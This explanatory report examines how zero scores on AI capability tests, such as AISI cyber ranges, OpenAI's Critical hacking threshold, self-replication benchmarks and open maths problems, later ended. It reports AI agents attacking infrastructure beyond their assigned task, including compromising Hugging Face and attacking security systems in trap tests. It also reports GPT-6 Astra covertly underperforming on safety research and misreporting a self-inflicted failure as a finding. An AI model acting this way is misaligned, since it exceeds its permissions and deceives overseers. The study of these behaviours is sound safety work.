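In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early set of such tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (spreading and acquiring resources without human help) and reasoning about themselves. They found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities "in the models we evaluated", but flagged early warning signs. This finding did not extend to later models. DeepMind later went further for Gemini 2.5 Pro and assumed that models developed between tests would stay below the dangerous level.

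Later models improved quickly at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has run hacking exercises since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete its beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert tasks 73% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives AISI's results as 85% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026.

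### Three simulated networks

Each of those exercises tests one skill. To see whether models can carry out a long attack, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

| Range | Model | Results published | Complete successes |
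|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
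| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed to complete The Last Ones before Mythos Preview succeeded. Some of their zeros are more informative than others. AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 after 10 million tokens per run, a tenth of what Mythos Preview had. Four others got only five runs each at the full 100 million tokens. A model with Mythos Preview's 30% success rate would fail five runs in a row 17% of the time. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten full runs each, and such a model would fail all ten only 3% of the time, so those two do seem to have been worse than Mythos Preview.

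AISI also counted the steps each model completed, and these counts showed progress that the zero scores did not. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the whole attack in about 22% of runs, and one that averaged 22 would do so in about 46%. The actual rates were 0% and 30%, which suggests that the later steps are harder, although with only ten runs per model the gap could be due to chance. Either way, a model that regularly gets halfway is unlikely to be many generations from a first success.

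Cooling Tower, which centres on the systems that control industrial equipment, went unsolved slightly longer. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned that this was little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had kept working on the same model, and no new generation had come out between the two versions. The difference could also be luck. If the April version also had ten attempts and the two versions were equally good, all three successes would go to the newer one about 11% of the time.

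Counts this small also vary between reports. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while OpenAI's July card gives two of ten.

AISI then built Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took experts five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and that both newer models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

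The range's designers expected several models in a row to score zero, but only one did. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, and its zero on the harder network gave no indication that its successor would succeed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several caveats to the successes. The network had automated protection but no security staff, its software lacked the latest patches, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions make it harder to say what the Astra models could do to a real company. They also make GPT-5.6 Sol's zero stronger evidence of inability, assuming Sol had the same starting position, because it failed on a network that was easier than planned.

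### From "unable to" to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a level for hacking called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks of every severity on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

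In the GPT-5.6 card, published on July 9, 2026, OpenAI had to argue that the new models were below this level. Its most open-ended test had GPT-5.6 Sol try to exploit widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, in campaigns that lasted several days. The model found promising flaws and got further with some of them than GPT-5.5 had, but it "did not independently produce a functional full chain exploit", meaning a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence against classifying the model as Critical.

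In the card's summary, OpenAI writes that the models "were unable to carry out" complete attacks on hardened targets in testing and that they "do not reach" the Critical level. The first phrase describes a failure to produce an attack in particular runs as an inability during testing, which is a slightly stronger claim. The second goes slightly further, to a classification that governs how OpenAI releases the models. In the detailed section, OpenAI does state some of the conditions, limiting the failure to the software tested and to "standard configurations".

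OpenAI also applied the result to two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, because they did worse than Sol on easier tests. That inference is reasonable as long as the smaller models have no relevant skill that Sol lacks. The same reasoning does not support a claim about a stronger model, and OpenAI did not make one. It wrote that defenders had an opportunity that "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve".

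Twenty-nine days later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a stronger model still in development. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, released with GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as the company's first at the Critical level.

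The July conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol has held up fairly well. Zero Energy tests the second way of reaching Critical because it gives the model only a goal, and Sol failed there too when AISI tested it independently. But the July result did not mean that Critical capabilities were far off, as became clear within two months.

### A zero that carries almost no information

Some zero scores in the GPT-5.6 card deserve less weight than OpenAI's main test. The security company Irregular tested the model on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding and using unknown flaws in current software and hardware.

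| Difficulty | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Two successive models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored zero on the nine Elite challenges. Each zero would be more likely than not even if the Elite challenges were no harder than the Hard ones, the level below. Sol solved only 6% of the Hard challenges, and at that rate it would fail all nine Elite challenges 57% of the time. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.5 is 59%. The difficulty labels are also rough, since Sol did about as well on Medium challenges as on Easy ones.

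Marking rules can hide dangerous abilities as well. ExploitGym, another hacking test in the card, gives credit only if the model attacks the intended flaw and succeeds in running its own code, so an agent that breaks into something else scores zero. In July 2026, agents taking this test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later set traps in a simulated version to see whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when the assigned task was very hard or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Scoring only the assigned task would not have recorded these attempts.

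### Biology and replication

One of OpenAI's biology tests has produced scores near zero for several models. The model sees five similar candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target, and has to identify the one that does. The figures are for success at least once in four attempts:

- GPT-5.4 Thinking: 3.5%
- GPT-5.5: 0.4%
- GPT-5.5 Pro: 0.0%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.6%

After consulting 20 experts, OpenAI provisionally set 30% as the score that would suggest a worrying ability. All four models are well below that.

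The scores are also well below guessing. Someone who picked one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, and at least once in four independent attempts 59% of the time, so the scores can't simply reflect knowledge of biochemistry. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI did not specify how many of the five proteins attach. If an answer has to name exactly the right set, a model that names two candidates fails even when one of them is correct. Its score could rise a great deal if it began naming only one, with no better knowledge of proteins. Both a low score and a sudden rise in this format are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

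Replication tests measure whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark that breaks replication into component tasks so that partial progress is visible. The RepliBench paper concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups. It still struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

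An inability argument based on such results holds only until a new model can supply the few missing components or a person does. The paper warned that either could happen soon. A single test of complete replication could not have shown this, because it would have recorded only a failure.

### When a failed test is good evidence

If testers who understand a dangerous task try hard to get a model to do it and the model fails, that is direct evidence about what the model can do. A developer can use this evidence to decide whether to release the model without a theory about the limits of language models. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example in this record because it failed in OpenAI's long campaigns and then in AISI's separate test.

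Repeated failures are stronger evidence of a barrier when more effort went into the attempts, and money is a convenient measure of effort. Irregular has proposed *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With no successes, the figure has no upper limit, but by the rule of three, an average success probably costs more than a third of what the tester has spent. For example, a hundred failed runs at $10 each cost $1,000 in total, which implies a cost per success above roughly $330. That bound is too low to rule out success by an attacker with $10,000.

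Testers rarely have time to run many more attempts. AISI often gets only a short window with a model before its release, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Its range results typically use ten attempts, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying is almost certain to succeed eventually.

Token limits cause a different problem, because they can stop a model that was going to succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular gave models far larger budgets than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the increase. They tended to lose track of what they had done or get stuck after an error, so a small budget was often enough to show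 what they could do.

The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If the same trend held at smaller budgets, the model would score about zero with 1 million tokens. A tester with that budget would report that the model could not do the task, even though it would succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

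Zero Energy gives an example of how much the limit matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its twelve successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours. If AISI had allowed one day per run, that model would have failed at least half the time.

AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its ordinary exercises, because it wants to compare new models with old ones and because the latest models succeed too often without a limit for their ability to be measured. AISI says the limit understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of AISI's six longest tasks with the limit, and every time on the sixth once AISI removed it. A low limit is therefore fine for tracking a trend but a poor basis for concluding that a model cannot do a task.

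A model may also score zero because it refuses the task. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers had used only the public versions, Astra might have looked less capable than Sol even though it is the more dangerous model. AISI therefore tested both with their hacking safeguards disabled. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as two ordinary pre-release versions. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than a refusal. Testers can no longer ignore it, because OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

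Finally, test conditions can make success easier or harder than it would be in a real attack. AISI's older ranges made it easier by having no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But real attackers can spend more, choose the weakest of many targets and step in when the model gets stuck. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and a model working alone may score zero on a range that it could complete with a few hints.

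### Margins, retests and easier tests

Even a valid zero score applies to only one model at one time, so developers have tried to build in a margin. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Its warning thresholds were to include a buffer of about sixfold, so that a model just below a threshold would still be short of the dangerous level at the next test, after a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Both companies have since revised their policies.

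A buffer of this kind works only if danger grows predictably with compute. The Cooling Tower results fit that assumption poorly, because a later version of the same model completed the range about a month after the earlier one had failed, well inside a three-month interval. AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new release. A testing schedule tied to releases would miss such jumps, and one tied to compute might too if the improvement came from better training methods that the adjustment failed to capture. New tools and harnesses can have a similar effect without any training. Retesting whenever one of these changes substantially would be safer, though nobody has a precise rule for what counts as substantial.

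For elicitation, AISI recommends larger budgets, repeated attempts and a plot of success against tokens. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the result does not reliably show the model's limit. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its 30% success rate was probably an underestimate. Testers can also plot the cost per success, which should fall as longer runs produce more successes and rise again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. It is sensible to set the token limit at the low point. If a task has no successes, testers cannot plot this curve and have to use a budget based on easier tasks. AISI also asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and money, because a reader who sees only "0%" cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the test was too short.

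The most useful precaution against a floor effect is to make the test easier until some model scores, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. Counting the steps a model completes on The Last Ones has much the same effect, as does ExploitBench, a hacking test that gives credit for up to 16 stages of progress on each flaw. Such scores let a developer see a model approaching a dangerous ability before it completes the whole task. They are less useful if the last stage requires a skill that the earlier ones don't. For example, OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol's main weakness was judging which flaws were worth pursuing, and a model can pass many intermediate stages without that skill.

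Easier tests also stop being useful once models solve nearly all of them. OpenAI chose its current 63 hacking exercises because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. AISI's own exercises are almost too easy to measure further progress, as Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. A developer therefore needs tests at several levels of difficulty at once, with models still scoring zero on the hardest and somewhere in the middle on the easier ones. If scores on the easier tests are rising quickly, the developer should not rely on the zero for plans that last more than a few months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI added that nobody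 could determine from its evidence when AI would reach a particular threshold.

OpenAI's decision in August used a different kind of margin, based on the burden of proof. The company acted once it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model in all its agentic uses, including training and evaluation. It concluded 25 days later that Astra had crossed the threshold.

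## How often long runs of failure have ended, and what forecasters expected

Models went from near zero to high scores on ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and AISI's simulated networks, but people write about these tests largely because the zeros ended, so these cases don't show that runs of zeros usually end. Suppose 100 tests have stood at zero for years and models then succeed on 20 of them. If writers mention all 20 successes but only five of the 80 failures, the success rate will appear to be 80% instead of 20%.

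In April 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's record on open problems as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Selection can also make AI look less capable than it is. Epoch AI built a test from tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That was sensible, but if a test drops every task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always look like things AI cannot do.

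### What surveys of benchmarks can show

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. They traced how the best score on each benchmark rose over time, and an algorithm sorted 1,079 of these curves, from 654 benchmarks, into three groups by shape:

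- 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then stalled.
- 241 (22%) stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

Late jumps are therefore common, but 22% is not the chance that a flat record will end, because the survey includes only flat stretches that ended. To enter the sample, a curve needed at least five entries over at least a year, and each entry was a new best score. A test on which every model scores zero would have only one entry, so it would be left out.

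Many benchmarks also drop out of use. Only about half of the 3,765 had results from three or more dates. When nobody submits new results, an old low score gives no information about newer models. The data end in mid-2022, before most of the tests in this report existed.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a newer survey by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, has a similar gap. They examined 60 language benchmarks and found that on 29 of them the top models' scores were too close to tell the models apart reliably. They distinguish *saturation*, where scores bunch near the highest achievable level, from *stagnation*, where scores bunch lower down and a new method might still raise them.

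However, their index does not distinguish solved tests from stuck ones. It is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If five models all score zero, there is no gap, so the index takes its maximum value of 1, just as it does for five perfect scores. The 29 therefore can't be read as a count of either solved or stuck tests.

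Tests stuck at zero were also unlikely to get into the sample. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in developers' reports from 2022 to 2025 and kept only those that appeared in at least five. A company has little reason to advertise a test on which its model scores zero. Neither survey followed a set of tests that started at zero to see how many later had scores above zero.

### Jumps in other technologies

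If a new method overcomes a barrier, progress should jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, measured how often such jumps occurred in 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats 32% as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of that size. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years' progress. These trends were image recognition around 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition, and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018.

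We can learn little about floor effects from these figures, because models that improve steadily while still scoring zero can reach their first success without a sudden jump in ability. In chess, for example, no program beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, yet programs' ratings rose fairly smoothly throughout.

### Conjectures that stayed open for a century

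A mathematical conjecture is either open or settled, so its history looks like a run of zeros that ends when it is resolved. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used a list of conjectures that AI Impacts had gathered from Wikipedia to estimate how long they stay open. The data fit a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures would still be open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any given year, however old it is.

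Bergal warns that remembered conjectures are not typical. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the solution rate look too high. They may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make it look too low.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the important zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line. These zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed. At Bergal's rate, a conjecture has a 37% chance of staying open for 167 years, so the hypothesis's age alone was not evidence that it was out of reach.

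On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it and two had confirmed that it proves the right statement.

The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, was also solved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. Riemann and Navier–Stokes are among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and six of those were open when the year began. If each of the six independently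 had a 0.6% chance of being settled in a given year, the chance of two or more being settled in the same year would be about 1 in 1,900.

Famous cases are a biased sample, but two larger sets of problems also show how much the rate has risen. The 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős were all open when Thomas Bloom chose them. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would settle one every two and a half years, but people and AI systems had settled 17 within two months of the benchmark's launch. OpenAI's unreleased model produced results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 open problems it tried. At Bergal's rate, it would take about 16 years to settle that share.

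At the rate of those two months, only about 12 of the 68 Erdős problems would still be open after a year. But current models probably solve the problems that suit them first, so progress on the remaining 51 is likely to be slower. Most of the conjectures are also less famous than those on Bergal's list, and OpenAI's 9% includes partial results.

The old rate was based on human attempts. People had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and for nearly all of that time no AI system could make a serious attempt. A forecaster who counted those years as failed AI attempts would have greatly overestimated the evidence for a barrier.

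Partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis gave little warning of the proof. Months beforehand, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier, although Claude had made progress on a related problem. A stronger clue came in October, when OpenAI released a batch of results that included one on a weaker version of the hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). By then, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, AI had proved that no relevant zero lies more than 3/8 from the critical line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2, and the full hypothesis says it is 0. AI had therefore closed a quarter of the gap, and it closed the rest in about six weeks.

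### Montezuma's Revenge and the DARPA Grand Challenge

Two older runs of failure are useful because their causes are well understood.

In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It did about as well as a professional games tester, or better, on more than half of them. DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the tester scored 4,367 points.

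In that game the player earns no points until they reach a key, which requires climbing down ladders, crossing a rope and jumping over a rolling skull. DQN explored by occasionally pressing buttons at random, and random presses almost never complete such a sequence. DQN therefore had no success to learn from, and a language model in reinforcement learning has the same problem when every attempt fails.

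Over the next year, improved versions of DQN raised scores on many other games but still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The zeros ended when researchers changed how the programs explored. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching screens it had rarely seen, and it visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. In 2018 an OpenAI program passed the average human score with a different novelty bonus. A year later a program called Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points by recording promising places, returning to them and exploring from there.

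This barrier was method-bound, because better learning from rewards could not help a program that never found a reward. The diagnosis was possible because the methods were improving on the other games while *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at zero.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, in the Mojave Desert. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile course. None finished, and the best, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, got a little over seven miles. In October 2005, 23 vehicles started a 132-mile course and five finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

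The best teams achieved something like a 26-fold improvement in reliability in 19 months, after a result of seven miles out of 142 that looked like the very beginning of a project. This estimate assumes that a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile. One that fails every seven miles on average would have less than a one in 100 million chance of finishing 142 miles. For an even chance of finishing the 2005 course, it would need to average about 190 miles between failures.

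The vehicles that finished the 2005 DARPA race did so without a change as fundamental as the one in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Stanley used machine learning to judge which ground was safe, but Sandstorm returned from the 2004 race with better software and finished second. All but one of the 2005 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. That pattern fits a floor effect. The run of failures was also very short, since DARPA had held the race only once before.

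### Tests still at zero in late 2026

Few well-known tests still have leading models at zero, partly because a test that every model fails attracts little attention. The clearest remaining cases are these:

| Test | Latest known record |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | No task done to the standard for employees by any of six models (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 51 of 68 problems unsolved by people or AI (late October 2026) |
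| Open problems that OpenAI tried | About 3,600 of 4,000 without a result (October 2026) |
| FrontierCyber, Elite level | 0 of 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |

The last row no longer reflects the leading models, since GPT-6 Astra has replaced GPT-5.6 Sol and is much better at hacking. The two mathematical rows cover only the problems left after models solved part of a larger set, so they are not evidence that AI cannot solve such problems in general.

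Epoch AI tests models on tasks that people do routinely. In an earlier trial, the researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could do parts of his job, and it failed every task. Epoch AI then wrote requirements for each task in a wider set. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still did not reach the standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

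Pass-or-fail scoring hides that progress. Suppose a task has ten equally hard, independent requirements, and a model must meet all of them to pass. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each requirement would pass about 1% of the time, and one with an 82% chance would pass about 14% of the time. The second model would still fail five such tasks in a row about half the time. If real tasks work this way, success could come soon.

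But some requirements are harder than others, and Hong and colleagues suggest that models may be meeting the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If the requirements that models still miss mostly depend on this kind of judgement, the average could keep rising without a model passing any task. The chart-making task is evidence against this, because a model did reach the standard and Epoch AI now partly automates the work.

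Scores on a similar test, the Remote Labor Index, rose from near zero in about a year. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and their score is the share of projects where their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### The argument from repeated failure

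The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that repeated failure reveals a barrier. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he reviewed game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. In each field he saw impressive early results on simple cases, followed by slower progress and disappointment.

Dreyfus's argument is stronger than a count of failures because he proposed a common cause for them. A person playing chess or reading a sentence notices what matters without checking everything else, and tolerates ambiguity until the context resolves it. The programs of the time followed explicit rules, and he argued that no list of rules could reproduce those abilities. Early successes did not refute this, because the simple cases did not require those abilities. His brother Stuart compared the researchers' optimism to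 claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

If programs fail in different fields because they lack the same ability, those failures together are stronger evidence of a barrier, and a better program of the same kind will fail in the same place. This argument depends on whether success requires the missing ability and whether every possible method lacks it.

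In chess, Deep Blue won mainly by searching millions of positions per second, the kind of approach Dreyfus had thought inadequate. It had nothing like a human player's sense of what matters. In translation and pattern recognition, the approach he criticised never produced the hoped-for results, and success came instead from neural networks that learn from examples. He had identified a real barrier in those two fields, but it applied only to writing rules by hand.

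The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a comparable argument about neural networks. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that common kinds of network learn patterns within the range of their training examples but do not reliably extend a rule beyond it. Much larger systems built later still made errors of this kind, which he took as a sign that increasing size would not fix the problem. In multiplication experiments by Dziri and colleagues, GPT-3 mastered the problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, which is the kind of evidence he has in mind.

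Some later successes are also consistent with this argument. A reasoning model that writes and runs a program is no longer a network working alone, and Marcus has long recommended combining networks with explicit symbols and rules. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean to check each step. But this defence limits the barrier to networks without tools, and such a barrier gives no reason to expect the systems companies actually build to keep failing. Häggström counts Marcus among the commentators whom the proof surprised.

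### Forecasts of benchmarks and olympiad medals

The MATH benchmark contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. When Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2021, the best model scored about 7%, and larger models did only slightly better than small ones. They calculated that if this trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion (5.4 × 10¹¹) parameters. Google had trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and used the most common of its many answers to each problem. The extrapolation was correct for the 2021 method but didn't apply to this new one.

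Professional forecasters did somewhat better. In a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, they expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. They foresaw the rise, but it came three years earlier than they expected.

Two summaries of Steinhardt's forecasting contests agree that AI progress was faster than forecasters or experts expected, but they disagree about which group underestimated it more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that professional forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated it even more than forecasters did.

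A larger study allows a cleaner comparison. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened in AI:

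| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models in general would produce all four. It is therefore fairer to compare the forecasts one row at a time, and each row favours the experts' outlook by a factor of between 2 and 4. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 on the experts'.

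The olympiad result is the closest to a run of zeros, since a system either earns gold or does not. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point. This was strong evidence that a system could earn gold the following year, but forecasters in 2022 did not have it.

Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, most of them outside AI, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters, and may have narrowly beaten the no-change rule.

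A forecaster can have good average accuracy and still miss every first success. If nine model generations fail a test and the tenth passes, someone who always predicts failure with certainty is right nine times out of ten. This forecaster's Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, is 0.10, where lower is better. Someone who gives success a 10% chance each time scores 0.09, which is only slightly better, although only this second forecaster allowed for the success.

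Models solved FrontierMath problems sooner than some experts expected. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, models solved under 2% of its problems, and Tao expected the hardest ones he had seen to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Within 19 months, models had solved most of the corrected version of the benchmark. But Tao's 2023 prediction that AI, properly used, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research by 2026 has held up well.

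### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, was that the next million-dollar Clay problem would be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came five years before the first date, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 33 years before the second. Only 61 people had made the first forecast and 21 the second, so they are a weak guide to what mathematicians in general believed.

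Forecasters responded to AI's results during 2026, but not enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. If this figure is comparable with the earlier one, they had made their forecast 24 years earlier within one year, and it was still nine years too late. Aaronson was more cautious. When somebody asked him at dinner the night before the announcement whether a proof by AI was still several years away, he replied that one could no longer be sure of such things.

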